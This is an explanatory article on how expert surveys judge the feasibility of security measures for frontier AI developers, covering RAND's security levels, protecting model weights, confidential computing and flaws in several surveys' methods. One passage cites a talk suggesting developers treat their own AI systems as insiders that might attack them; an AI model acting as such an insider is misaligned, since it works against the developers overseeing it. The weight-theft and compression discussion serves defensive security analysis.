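# Expert surveys on the feasibility of security measures in frontier AI development

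## What does it mean to ask experts whether a security measure is feasible?

In an expert survey on the feasibility of security measures, researchers ask specialists in AI, cybersecurity, hardware and policy structured questions about what they think could protect advanced AI systems, how soon and at what cost. Such surveys are a form of expert elicitation, a set procedure for obtaining and recording specialists' judgments about something that nobody can yet measure. The specialists who take part in a study are called its panel.

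The measures protect frontier AI developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A security measure protects an AI system or its infrastructure from theft, sabotage or misuse. It may be a piece of hardware, a software restriction or a rule about who can enter a room. "Safeguard" is a broader term for any step meant to reduce harm from an AI system.

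### What a developer has to protect, and from whom

The obvious target is a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who copies them has the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars. It adds that a thief could remove the model's safeguards and would face none of the legal or commercial pressures that restrain the original developer.

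Model weights are a definite object, which makes them easier to guard than know-how. A frontier model fills terabytes of storage, and most people who work with one never need to read the whole file. This is partly why RAND (2024), a US research organisation, focused on weights in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study whose vocabulary much of the field now uses. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* describes how a training method may sit in source code, documents and engineers' heads at once, and how a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) adds the threat of sabotage. An enemy could tamper with training data or the model itself, perhaps so gradually that nobody notices. She also wants developers to treat their own AI systems as a new kind of insider that might attack them.

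The security measures that make sense depend on the attacker. RAND sorted attackers into five categories by resources and skill, and matched a security level to each.

| Level | Attackers the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate, opportunistic effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
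| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

The levels are cumulative, and the top one requires far more than the bottom one. At SL1, a developer requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from a phone. At SL5, it keeps the weights, apart from copies in production use, on a network with no connection to the outside world. It also maintains eight independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. RAND hedged its definition of SL5 more than the rest. It describes an SL4 system as one that "can likely" thwart its attackers, but an SL5 system only as one that could "plausibly" be claimed to do so.

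RAND offered its lists of measures as rough benchmarks and warned against reading them as a standard. "This company is at SL3" can therefore mean either that the company has put the listed measures in place or that it would actually stop a crime syndicate. The second claim is much harder to check.

### Where developers stand now

Bengio and colleagues judge that security varies across the industry and may not be enough against sophisticated attackers. Some developers have committed to protecting their weights from crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's ASL-3 standard as covering criminal groups, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. Theft by state-level adversaries falls under a higher standard.

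In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads a group planning for SL5, guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports that Anthropic replied that countering advanced state-backed threats needed more investment, while OpenAI said it used multiple layers of protection. The two estimates suggest slow movement over eighteen months, but they are weak evidence of a trend because one is an informal guess and the other comes from anonymous sources.

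Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. However, RAND had already counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

### What "feasible" can mean

Asking experts whether a security measure is feasible can mean asking at least four different questions. An engineer may consider whether the measure is physically possible, and a chief executive whether it fits next year's budget.

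The narrowest version of the question concerns technical feasibility, meaning whether present or near-term knowledge is enough to build a measure that works, leaving aside cost and political will. Whether anyone can build it by a given date is a separate question, and the answers can differ widely, as RAND's treatment of SL5 shows. RAND left out of its SL5 list anything that needed novel research or whose feasibility was unknown, yet wrote in the same chapter that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible." Both can be true because the knowledge more or less existed in 2024, but nobody had done the development work.

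Experts' time estimates also depend on the starting point they assume. Bengio and colleagues write that some improvements could come fairly quickly with coordinated effort, while securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the SL5 Task Force's mission as giving US developers the option of SL5, which they could activate within three to six months of choosing to. An expert who says "six months" may be assuming that years of preparation have already happened.

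Whether a developer can adopt a security measure depends only partly on money. Thiergart argues that keeping information in strict compartments, as US intelligence programmes do, would reduce AI companies' productivity by a prohibitive amount, that government clearances take too long, and that few leading engineers would agree to move to the desert to work beside a data centre.

Adoption is a further hurdle, since an available and affordable measure can still go unused. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists distribution, integration and organisational capacity among the barriers that can delay or prevent adoption even where fixes exist. Competition probably makes adoption harder, because tighter access controls could slow a company down while its rivals carry on.

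Attackers adapt, which the first four questions don't account for, so a fifth question is whether the measure would still work once attackers knew about it. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes hardware that caps how much data can leave the servers holding the weights, for example at 5 per cent of the weights' size per year. At that rate, stealing a full copy would take twenty years. But a thief could compress the weights first, a tactic that *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) investigates, and tenfold compression would cut the time to two years. RAND partly anticipated this and advised developers to set their limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are.

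RAND's interviewees also disagreed about output caps on several of these questions at once. Some thought the caps extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous to legitimate work. A single yes-or-no question about feasibility would not have separated the disagreement about effectiveness from the one about side effects.

### Confidential computing, five ways

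Encryption protects a file on a disk or as it crosses a network. To run a model, however, a chip has to use the decrypted weights, which anyone with deep enough access to the machine could then read. Confidential computing aims to prevent this by running the model inside a trusted execution environment, an area that the rest of the system cannot read. The hardware issues a cryptographic proof, called an attestation, of which code is running there. For model weights, RAND also requires that the decryption key never leave the environment and that only audited, signed code run inside it.

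Asking experts whether a security measure is feasible can mean asking whether anyone can build it. In mid-2024, the experts RAND consulted agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the strategic next step for weight security. RAND judged it feasible in the near term but not yet ready for production. By August 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) treated that question as settled for inference, the running of a finished model to answer queries. The remaining question was how much the protection reduces throughput.

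If experts are asked when the measure will be feasible, the answer is "now" for inference and later for training. Gekker and colleagues note that most current efforts concern inference, although training systems handle equally sensitive material, including unfinished versions of the model that took months of computing to produce. The field also lacks a common standard for checking attestations from different makers' hardware.

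Confidential computing's effect on speed and cost depends on the set-up. On NVIDIA's H100 chip, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly stable loss of throughput, but the larger of two models could reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests than without protection. Recent measurements surveyed in *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) suggest near-normal speed under the right workloads. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found cases where protected general-purpose processors gave better value than protected H100s. An expert asked only whether confidential computing is affordable has to guess the chip, the model and the number of users.

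Gekker and colleagues call the gap between demonstrations of confidential computing and production systems "substantial". The obstacles they name are managing keys at scale, monitoring a system without seeing inside it, and responding to a break-in when the company's own investigators cannot enter the sealed area. Microsoft is working on such systems with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic. The experts who scored priorities for the study ranked confidential computing fourth for importance, but it did not make their top ten for cost-effectiveness.

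Feasibility is hardest to judge when the attacker adapts. According to *CloakLM* (2026), model weights sit unencrypted in the graphics chip's own memory even in confidential mode, because decrypting them at every step would slow the chip too much. Access rules keep unauthorised code out of that memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* instead describes the weights there as encrypted. The *CloakLM* account is more specific, and it fits RAND's 2024 warning that confidential computing on graphics chips lacked protection against physical attack. A panellist thinking of a prying cloud administrator could reasonably call confidential computing feasible, while one thinking of a state's engineers with physical access to the hardware could reasonably disagree.

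### Why ask experts at all

Where measurement is possible, it is better than asking experts. For example, the number of words per second a chip produces under confidential computing can be measured with benchmarks. But there is little to measure for the strongest protections. Nobody has built a complete SL5 system, so there is no track record to inspect.

Secrecy is another obstacle. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most such intruders also stay hidden for years. A count of known breaches would therefore understate the danger, and the absence of a confirmed weight theft is weak evidence that the weights are safe. Experts can confirm that some secret attacks happened without revealing the details. RAND put a few attack methods on its list because several experts testified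 that real cases existed, though the evidence was not public.

Tests could fill some of the gap. Companies do hire red teams, specialists who attack a system with its owner's permission, but imitating a leading state is much harder. Gekker and colleagues think that government teams drawing on actual intelligence could test developers better than commercial ones, but they list this as a project for others to develop. They also report that regulators and companies still lack practical ways to verify whether a developer meets the existing security frameworks, and they leave to future research whether organisations that do well in such assessments suffer fewer incidents. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* also describes much uncertainty about whether it is even feasible for attackers to steal weights over a network.

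Researchers collect expert judgments in several ways. In a survey, many people answer the same questions separately, often on a Likert scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Interviews are less uniform but let researchers hear people's reasons; RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, industry and the AI companies. In a scoring workshop, a panel meets to discuss and rate a list of options. Gekker and colleagues held one with 14 participants, and had seven other experts judge how hard each option would be to carry out. In a Delphi panel, experts answer anonymously in repeated rounds, and between rounds they see the group's answers and reasons and may revise their own. Studies often combine these methods. RAND showed its interviewees draft scores for each kind of attack, asked for corrections, and then held workshops where experts debated the scores.

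## What do experts say when asked directly whether a measure is feasible?

In August 2024, 76 experts rated 27 safeguards for advanced AI and could mark any of them "not feasible". For every safeguard, at least 91 per cent of the experts did not choose that answer. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* that an overwhelming majority thought all 27 technically feasible. In the same year, however, RAND called the highest level of security impossible for now. Much of the difference comes from how the question was asked.

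### From 110 ideas to 27 measures

Uuk and colleagues wanted their survey to inform the European Union's codes of practice with evidence about which measures reduce risk. The EU had just passed its AI Act, and its AI Office had until May 2025 to produce the codes, which would show developers of general-purpose models how to comply. The survey took four kinds of risk from the Act: disruption of critical sectors, including by cyberattack; harm to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; and bias and discrimination. It concerned the largest models of the day, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

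The team reviewed academic papers, company reports and policy documents, listed 110 overlapping entries, and condensed them to 37 measures. Fifteen people at a Californian conference of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group, then rated how effective each measure would be over the next five years. After a workshop with them, the team settled on 27 measures. It dropped some of the lowest-rated ones, including restrictions on deepfakes and labels for AI-generated content, and kept others only as part of a bundle.

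Answers about feasibility are harder to interpret when one survey item combines several measures. The pilot had a separate item for requiring two people to approve a critical decision, which is a concrete security measure. The final survey combined it with chief risk officers, ethics boards and internal auditors, so an expert who doubted one part could say so only in a comment. Most of the measures RAND lists for protecting model weights, from output caps to isolated networks, fell under a single item called "advanced information security".

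### The question and the answers

For each measure, the experts rated on a five-point Likert scale how far they agreed that it would effectively reduce each of the four risks. They could instead choose "I don't know" or "not feasible". Uuk and colleagues reserved "not feasible" for measures that nobody could implement robustly because the scientific or technical understanding was not mature enough, a definition close to technical infeasibility in the narrow sense. They asked anyone who chose this option to explain why.

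The experts also had to assume that the law required each measure, that developers implemented it well, and that a capable regulator supervised them. This was meant to separate their views on the measures from their worries about enforcement. Each expert had to give 108 ratings, with space for reasons, and then picked the ten measures they thought would work best in combination.

The experts distinguished between measures when judging effectiveness. Depending on the risk, 70 to 91 per cent agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would help, and 51 to 84 per cent agreed that filtering a model's inputs and outputs would.

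Few experts said that any of the measures was not feasible. Customer identity checks, which banks call know-your-customer screening, drew the most "not feasible" answers, at 9 per cent. Unlearning, a family of techniques for removing a specific harmful ability from a model, drew 8 per cent. The proposal that developers share safety cases with a regulator came third, at 7 per cent. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The eight measures that Uuk and colleagues recommended were each rated feasible in at least 97 per cent of answers.

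At most 7 per cent of the experts, or about five people, therefore marked advanced information security as infeasible. Opinions on its effectiveness were mixed, and it was not among the eight recommended measures. In the comments, one expert called it a "no-brainer", and another a "bare minimum" that would do little to advance AI safety. Several thought its value depended on how much more dangerous private models were than public ones. One said there was no precedent for stealing such a model, although RAND had by then counted at least one irreversible leak.

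The published summary of these comments contains nothing on whether a developer could keep a capable state out. The item referred to advanced cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders but did not specify an attacker, so an expert thinking of SL3 and one thinking of SL5 were answering different questions.

### What the 91 per cent contains

The survey form used by Uuk and colleagues had no option for saying that a measure was feasible, so no expert stated this. Uuk and colleagues counted everyone who had not ticked "not feasible" as judging the measure feasible, including people who thought it would fail to reduce risk and people who had ticked "I don't know".

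Experts who answered "not feasible" also could not rate the measure's effectiveness. An expert might believe that unlearning would greatly reduce biological risk if it worked, but that nobody could yet make it work. That expert could tick "strongly agree" or "not feasible", but not both. The instructions pushed towards "strongly agree", since it is hard to assume that a measure is well executed while reporting that nobody knows how to execute it.

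The choice of measures probably raised the figure too. One question guiding the selection was whether some companies had already implemented a measure. Measures chosen this way should score well on feasibility, and their score is weak evidence about harder measures that were left out.

Uuk and colleagues also do not explain how they turned each expert's four answers about a measure into one percentage. The experts answered once per risk, and could tick "not feasible" for one risk while rating the other three. This matters for a measure like unlearning, which several experts thought more promising against a specific danger, such as knowledge of chemical weapons, than against a diffuse one, such as bias.

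Some experts may have used "not feasible" for objections unrelated to the maturity of the science. Identity checks were called not feasible most often, though some of the experts pointed out that banks have long done them. The doubts in the comments were mostly about usefulness or side effects: such checks cannot reach people who run a downloaded model, advanced attackers would get round them, and they could violate privacy.

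The published list of measures describes safety cases in exactly the same words as another item, transparent governance structures. This is probably a mistake in the write-up, because the experts' comments mention an exception for proprietary information that the printed description lacks. But readers still can't tell exactly what the five or so sceptics of safety cases were rejecting.

Only 24 of the 76 experts wrote anything about feasibility, and their views were more mixed than the totals suggest. They doubted that anyone could forecast a model's abilities well enough to assess its risks before training. Several thought chemical or biological risks could be assessed before release, though they worried about bias when companies assess themselves. They considered unlearning too new and not robust enough, and feared that a model could recover what it had unlearned. They thought filtering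 dangerous material out of the training data was laborious and likely to weaken the model. Uuk and colleagues warn that these 24 may not represent the whole panel.

Nine per cent of 76 is about seven people. If the 52 who did not comment had not weighed feasibility at all, and all seven sceptics about identity checks were among the 24 who did comment, then seven of the 24 considered opinions, or 29 per cent, would be against the measure.

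This is an illustration, not an estimate. The seven were plausibly among the commenters, since the instructions asked them to explain themselves. However, many of the experts who did not comment may have considered the question and found the answer obvious. Few people would feel the need to comment on whether a company can run a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that their survey did not fully capture the difficulties of real-world implementation, or how much these vary between measures, and that the result may be an overly optimistic picture of feasibility. Several participants told them that the ratings depended on some large "ifs". Others wanted specific scenarios, such as a state using AI to develop a new pathogen. The researchers also suspect that low participation from industry left them with less practical knowledge about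 feasibility. They list information security among the areas where better technical understanding would help, even though at least 93 per cent of respondents considered it feasible.

These are fair replies, but they appear among the study's limitations, and someone who reads only the summary is told that experts found everything feasible. A safer reading is that few experts, when given the chance, objected that the science behind these 27 measures was too immature. That is credible evidence that incident reporting or whistleblower protection can be put in place, but it leaves largely open whether unlearning, or security that would stop a leading state, is feasible.

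### Asking what developers should do

Uuk and colleagues built on an earlier survey that had not asked about feasibility. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports how 51 experts responded to 50 statements in spring 2023. Those statements became the first 50 entries on the list of 110. Each said what "AGI labs" should do, meaning companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind that aim to build artificial general intelligence, which is AI that at least matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The experts answered on a five-point scale or chose "I don't know". They took a median of 11 minutes, or between 13 and 22 seconds per statement, depending on how many of the 20 optional statements a person answered.

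On average, 85.2 per cent of respondents agreed with a statement and 4.6 per cent disagreed. Most of the statements about security received about as much agreement as the rest, as this selection shows.

| What developers should do | Agree | Disagree | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take adequate measures against state or industrial espionage | 97.4% | 2.6% | 0% |
| Eventually match or exceed the security of intelligence agencies | 88.2% | 5.9% | 2.0% |
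| Check customers' identity before giving access to powerful models | 86.8% | 0% | 2.6% |
| Have at least two people make critical decisions | 84.2% | 2.6% | 7.9% |
| Contain sufficiently dangerous models, for example on isolated machines | 80.4% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Comply with information security standards | 78.4% | 5.9% | 13.7% |
| Have a system for tracking all copies of powerful models' weights | 76.9% | 2.6% | 7.7% |

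These figures measure whether experts approve of a measure, which can differ from whether they think it is feasible. An expert could want developers to match the security of intelligence agencies and still agree with RAND's judgment, a year later, that nobody could yet reach SL5. Identity checks are the clearest example. In 2023, none of the 38 experts who rated them disagreed with them, but in 2024 experts marked them infeasible more often than any other measure. The panels and the wording differed, so this does not show that anyone had changed their mind.

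Low approval is just as hard to interpret. The statement with the least support, that developers should notify one another before deploying powerful models, averaged 0.4 on a scale from −2 to 2. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues suggest that respondents may have thought this undesirable or doubted that it was feasible. The survey did not ask for reasons, so we cannot tell which.

It did not specify a date either, so some respondents may have taken "should" to mean now, and others to mean in three to five years or as AGI approaches. For a security measure that takes years to build, their answers could depend on which date they assumed.

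Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues suspect that their abstract wording raised agreement, but they call the high agreement "a feature, not a bug" because it gives those who write standards a foundation to build on. That defence is reasonable for a survey about goals, but it would not work for one about feasibility, which depends on the details that abstract wording leaves out. Some of those details came up in a workshop the team held while the survey was open. When asked what stood in the way of agreed best practices, participants named the lack of criteria for judging audits, the race to be first, and fears about antitrust law and liability.

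### Asking about the obstacles

A later survey with the same lead author, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), came closer to addressing feasibility by asking about obstacles. It presented 98 statements to 166 experts in autumn 2024, though not everyone answered every question. A threshold is a point, fixed in advance, beyond which a developer has to take further precautions, which can include stronger security. A developer might set one at a certain level of computing power, a dangerous ability or an estimated probability of harm.

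This time the experts could explain their answers in comment boxes. A separate public consultation, with six open questions, drew 45 participants.

On the same scale from −2 to 2, the experts agreed that developers lacked reliable ways to estimate risk (1.23) and that the limits of existing tests made it hard to set thresholds based on a model's abilities (1.21). They also agreed that it was still unclear which precautions would be adequate for a given level of ability (1.13). They agreed more strongly that conflicts of interest could influence the process (1.54). One participant in the consultation wrote of risk estimates that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability."

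Uuk and colleagues included thresholds of this kind, set by a third party, in their list and reported that 97 per cent of experts found them feasible. Weeks later, another panel agreed that the methods for telling whether a model had crossed such a threshold were unreliable. The two results can both be right, since the panels differed and a threshold may be useful even when measurement is poor. Still, the contrast suggests that experts report more difficulties when a survey lists them than when they have to raise them themselves.

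Listing plausible obstacles also has a risk, because it invites respondents to agree with each one. Schuett, Choi and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. They never asked whether thresholds were an appropriate tool, so their survey may have implied that thresholds were desirable. Some of the wording was also ambiguous. "Thresholds should be enforceable" could describe a property of a good threshold or a need for new legal powers. Even when respondents clearly say that an obstacle exists, we don't learn how long it would take to remove.

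### A better-worded question

None of the three surveys asked whether developers could build a precisely described measure by a given date. A survey that did so would ask about feasibility and effectiveness separately, so that nobody had to give up one answer to record the other. "Feasible" would be an answer that people had to choose, and "I don't know" would count as no opinion. The question would also name the attacker and state what to assume about money and law. For advanced information security, it might read:

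> Suppose a leading AI developer decides today to protect its unreleased model weights against the most capable state intelligence services. Money and legal permission are no obstacle. How likely is it that the protection will work within three years?

The survey would need to define "work". For example, a protection could count as working if a team with a leading state's skills and resources tried for six months to copy the weights and failed. A follow-up question could cover the main obstacle, such as missing research, hardware that does not yet exist or construction time. Respondents would only then estimate how much the protection would reduce a particular risk if it worked.

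Unlike "strongly agree", an answer such as "10 per cent, because the hardware does not exist" would give a government something to act on and let two experts discover that they disagree only about the hardware.

Better questions take longer to answer, however. Experts in the 2024 survey already had to give 108 ratings, and Uuk and colleagues thought that the survey's length and wide scope had put some people off. A separate feasibility question would add at least 27 more ratings, and estimating a probability takes more thought than ticking a box. Researchers would have to cover fewer measures or ask each expert only about the ones they know well. If a dozen people judged each measure, a figure like 9 per cent would represent one person's answer.

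## What changes when the question includes cost and effort?

Experts answering the model question above had to assume that money was no obstacle, which a funder or chief executive can't do. Two studies took cost or effort into account. One asked what a fixed sum would achieve, and the other scored how much effort each project would take. In both, some of the main protections for model weights ranked high for importance but lower, sometimes much lower, once cost or effort was included.

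### What $10 million would achieve in two years

Between December 2024 and March 2025, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues asked 53 specialists about 105 areas of AI reliability and security research for *Expert Survey* (2025). They wanted to tell funders, from charitable foundations to government agencies, which technical research would reduce risk most per extra dollar. Two of the survey's 20 categories concern security measures: cybersecurity for AI models, and the security of hardware and infrastructure.

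Respondents picked the categories they knew, read a short description of each area, and rated their agreement with two statements on a five-point Likert scale. They could also answer "I don't know".

The first statement, which measured importance, was that resolving the area's core challenges and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. "Severe harm" meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The second statement, which measured tractability, was that an additional, targeted investment of about $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress on those challenges.

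The first statement is conditional on success, so respondents who doubted that anyone could secure an AI supply chain could still rate doing so as important and record their doubt under tractability. Uuk and colleagues' earlier form did not allow both answers.

O'Brien and colleagues then combined the two averages into what they called a promise score:

> promise = average importance × average tractability

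The highest possible score is 25. The ranking covers 76 areas and excludes the 29 that had two or fewer ratings on either question. The table shows six of the thirteen areas in the two security categories, each rated by four to seven people. The ranks for importance alone are derived from the published averages.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Rank on importance | Rank on promise |
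|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | joint 3rd | 44th |
| Supply chain integrity | 4.57 | 3.00 | joint 7th | 41st |
| Confidential computing | 4.57 | 3.43 | joint 7th | 23rd |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 | 3.25 | joint 11th | 31st |
| Quantifying cyber threats from advanced models | 4.25 | 4.25 | joint 19th | 9th |
| Data centre security | 4.14 | 3.43 | joint 23rd | 34th |

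Access control, which covers who and what can reach the weights and through which interfaces, fell from joint third to 44th when the ranking included tractability. Weight security tied on importance with cyber evaluations, which test how well a model can attack or defend computer systems. But cyber evaluations ranked 26 places higher because they scored a full point more on tractability.

Quantifying cyber threats was the only one of the thirteen security areas to make the top twenty on promise, and it measures a danger without protecting anything. The same four people presumably rated both it and access control, since the two areas belong to the same category and each had four ratings. If so, those four were not pessimistic about everything in their field.

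### How firm these rankings are

The score is the product of the two ratings, so an area that does fairly well on both questions (4 × 4 = 16) can rank above one that excels only on importance (5 × 3 = 15). O'Brien and colleagues intended this because they thought an area had to do well on both to deserve priority.

However, the scores measure strength of agreement, not amounts of progress. "Strongly agree" counts as 5 and "strongly disagree" as 1, but nobody said that the first meant five times as much. Scoring the same answers from 0 to 4 would change the order of some areas. For example, tamper-proofing, now four places below access control, would rank above it.

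With so few raters, one person can also change an area's rank substantially. If one of the four people who rated access control had scored its tractability one step higher, it would have risen from 44th to 34th. O'Brien and colleagues describe their results as directional.

An average can also hide disagreement. Data centre security and confidential computing have the same average tractability, 3.43, from seven raters each. For data centre security, the published variance is so large that at least two raters must have strongly agreed that $10 million would bring progress, while at least two disagreed. A funder would learn more from what each side had in mind than from the average.

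The areas also overlap. The description of weight security mentions trusted execution environments, the basis of confidential computing, which has its own entry. Data centre security includes secure enclaves, which are much the same as trusted execution environments. An expert who thought this technology promising could favour it in three areas, while someone who knew only the cybersecurity category could do so in one.

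Finally, a security measure's importance depends on what happens after a theft. To agree that better key management would prevent a hundred deaths, a respondent has to believe that someone might steal the weights, that the thief or a later user would cause great harm with them, and that they could not cause the same harm with a model anyone can download. Two experts with identical views on key management could disagree about any of these points.

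### Too little money, or no solution?

O'Brien and colleagues take the low tractability scores as a sign that the security areas "likely require multi-year, larger-scale R&D programs." They recommend coordinated work on AI-specific cyber and infrastructure security over two to five years, with budgets above $10 million, and think governments are well placed to pay for it. Kraprayoon (2025), a co-author of the survey, made a similar case to the US federal government for coordinated research, including work on securing AI hardware and infrastructure.

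This interpretation is plausible. Ten million dollars is small compared with the hundreds of millions it costs to develop a leading model. Gekker and colleagues estimate that AI companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private investment. They think SL5 would take at least five years and need active support from national security agencies. An expert who accepted those estimates could be confident that SL5 is achievable and still doubt that a two-year grant would bring it much closer.

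IAPS's *Expert Survey*, a summary from the think tank behind the study, lists access control, supply chain integrity, weight security and confidential computing as low on tractability. However, only access control scored below 3, the neutral point on the survey's scale. Supply chain integrity scored exactly 3. Confidential computing and weight security scored higher, so on average their raters leaned towards thinking that $10 million would bring measurable progress.

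An expert might also disagree with the tractability statement for reasons other than a small budget. The necessary science might not exist, in which case more money would help slowly or not at all. Or companies might already be spending so much that another $10 million would make no visible difference.

A third possibility is that the solution is known and the obstacle is getting companies to adopt it. This may be partly true of access control. RAND's study of model weights already made it a priority to reduce the number of people with access to them. Companies may still be unwilling to accept the inconvenience of restricting access, and research funding can't change that.

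The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. It also included no question about what $100 million would achieve, so the claim that larger programmes would succeed is inferred from answers about a small one. A rater who thought $10 million would do nothing for supply chains may have thought the same of $1 billion.

A survey could offer several budgets, say $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion, and ask for the smallest that would probably produce a working measure within five years. Respondents could also answer that no amount would. This would distinguish those who see cost as the problem, and so choose $1 billion, from those who see the problem as technical feasibility.

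### Scoring importance and effort separately

Gekker and colleagues, from the AI security company Irregular, RAND and other organisations, published a different approach in 2026, without a fixed budget. They asked one group how important each project was and another how much effort it would take, then divided importance by effort.

The researchers began with five interviews, which produced a list of 60 possible projects. The 14 workshop participants, from industry, government and civil society, proposed more, and the researchers merged duplicates. The participants individually scored each project's importance from 1 to 5, then discussed their reasons in small groups. The final list had 68 projects.

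Seven experts scored effort in individual video interviews of about an hour, using a written rubric. The interviewers could explain the criteria but not offer opinions. "Cost" included money, organisational complexity, the need for coordination and the difficulty of carrying out the project.

Two researchers then searched public sources for existing work on each project, going back about five years. They counted an effort only if it was aimed specifically at the project and was large enough to make substantial progress, which ruled out student work and hackathon demonstrations. The three results went into one formula:

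> cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The "+ 1" stands for the new project a reader might start. If three groups are already working on a problem, Gekker and colleagues assume that a fourth would contribute a quarter of the total. They chose equal shares because they had no information on how much each group contributes.

This makes sense for projects that duplicate one another, such as a second library of the same training materials. It makes less sense for confidential computing, because chip makers, cloud providers and AI developers need one another's work. The formula also lowers a measure's score when many capable teams are already building it, although their activity is some evidence that the measure is feasible. A low cost-effectiveness score should therefore not count as an expert judgment that the measure is infeasible.

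Before averaging the importance scores, Gekker and colleagues converted them to a much wider scale.

| Score given | Value in the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | −10 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 100 |

The conversion makes one top score worth ten of the next highest. Gekker and colleagues defend this by saying that the values follow the wording of the scoring guide participants used. If the guide described a 5 as vastly more important than a 4, a plain average would misrepresent what participants meant. This defence is good if the wording was clear, but the paper gives the values without the wording. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings.

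### How far one rater can move a project

Confidential computing ranked fourth for importance, with an average score of 42.73. Eleven raters would produce that average if four gave it the top score of 100 and seven gave it the second-highest score of 10, since 470 ÷ 11 is 42.73.

If one of the four people who gave confidential computing a 5 had given it a 4, its average would have been 34.55 and it would have dropped from fourth to tenth. If one of the seven who gave it a 4 had given it a 5, its average would have risen to 50.91 and it would have ranked first.

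These eleven scores are a reconstruction, since Gekker and colleagues didn't publish individual scores. They match the reported standard deviation on the wide scale (43.29), but not quite the one on the original five-point scale (0.52), where they give 0.48 or 0.50, depending on the formula. Four top scores and six second-highest scores would give 0.52, so one rating may be missing from that calculation.

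The same method shows how much the wide scale affects the averages. A national deterrence strategy (a US policy on how to respond to theft or sabotage of AI systems) ranked first for importance, with an average of 46.89. That average is consistent with nine raters giving four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and one 2, which would average 4.00 on the original scale.

Confidential computing averages 4.36 on the original scale, the highest of any project. Nobody gave it less than a 4, but a smaller share of its raters gave it a 5 than did so for deterrence. The plain average favours a project that everyone thinks important over one that some people think supremely important, and the wide scale does the opposite. Either choice is defensible, but a reader who sees only the ranking wouldn't know that deterrence comes first because of the scale used.

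The project ranked first for cost-effectiveness is even more sensitive to one person's score. It is an AI security resource hub, a public collection of tools, guidance and training materials. Its average importance was 8.75, which is consistent with twelve raters whose converted scores total 105, with 100 from one person and 5 from the other eleven combined.

If that one person had given the hub a 4, its average importance would have fallen to 1.25 and its cost-effectiveness would have fallen from 2.29 to 0.33. The tenth project on the list scored 0.51, so the hub would have dropped from first place to outside the top ten. Guidance on responding to AI security incidents, which ranked fourth, also depends on a single 5 and would have dropped out of the top ten if that rating had been a 4.

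Saying that "experts ranked a resource hub the most cost-effective priority" suggests wide agreement, but most of the panel seem to have given it a 3 or less. The rater could still be right, and may have known that small companies were struggling without such a hub.

### Effort decides the ranking

Gekker and colleagues did not publish their effort scores or their counts of existing work, but they did publish scores for importance and cost-effectiveness. Dividing importance by cost-effectiveness gives the formula's denominator, effort × (existing efforts + 1), which the last column shows for eight projects. The largest figures are rough because the published cost-effectiveness scores have only two decimal places.

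| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness | Effort × (existing + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security resource hub | 8.75 | 2.29 | 4 |
| Specifications for top-tier red-teaming | 18.00 | 1.27 | 14 |
| Assessment and auditing protocols | 36.83 | 1.74 | 21 |
| Background checks for sensitive staff | 24.20 | 0.48 | 50 |
| Technical security standards | 32.50 | 0.54 | 60 |
| Public-private partnerships on security | 38.50 | 0.17 | about 230 |
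| Tamper-proof hardware for weights | 35.54 | 0.03 | about 1,200 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 | about 2,100 |

Confidential computing scored about five times as high as the hub on importance, but its cost was more than 400 times as high, even allowing for rounding. If all eleven raters had given it the top score for importance, its cost-effectiveness would still have been no more than 0.06.

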